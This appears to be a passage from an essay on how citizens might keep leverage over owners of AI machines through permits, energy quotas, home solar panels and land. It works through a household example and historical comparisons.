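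Permits offer citizens the most direct way to withhold something from machine owners. Citizens do not need to own a large share of the machines, and owners cannot get around the permits by building more. But unlike workers, who can strike without anyone's enforcement, permit holders rely on the state to stop unlicensed machines. Citizens could therefore use permits against companies while the government was on their side, but not against the government itself, which would probably exempt its own army from the start.

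The same limit applies to energy quotas, but they could guarantee households enough electricity while letting citizens refuse to sell the rest to data centres. No country has given citizens quotas that machine owners have to buy, so the argument that quotas would give citizens political power is theoretical.

Solar panels would help Maria keep her electricity if she lost her income, which could make it easier for her to join a strike with permits or shares, but they would not let her stop anyone else's machines. An 8-kilowatt system in a reasonably sunny place might produce about 11,000 kilowatt-hours a year. Maria uses 9,600, so she could cover her needs over the year and have enough left to run an H100 for about 1,400 hours. But most home systems switch off during a blackout unless they have a battery and special wiring, and even a good battery cannot store summer power for winter.

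Land could also help people hold out, particularly if they owned their homes and could grow some food. But only owners of the few places that machines needed could use their land to stop production. If AI needed at most 1% of the Earth's surface, most landowners could refuse to sell without affecting production, and the state could force the others to give up their land for compensation. Past cases give little reason to expect land to provide more power than this. Owning land gave homesteaders no control over the railroads and Taiwan's small farmers no control over the state, and it did not save Millidge's aristocrats.
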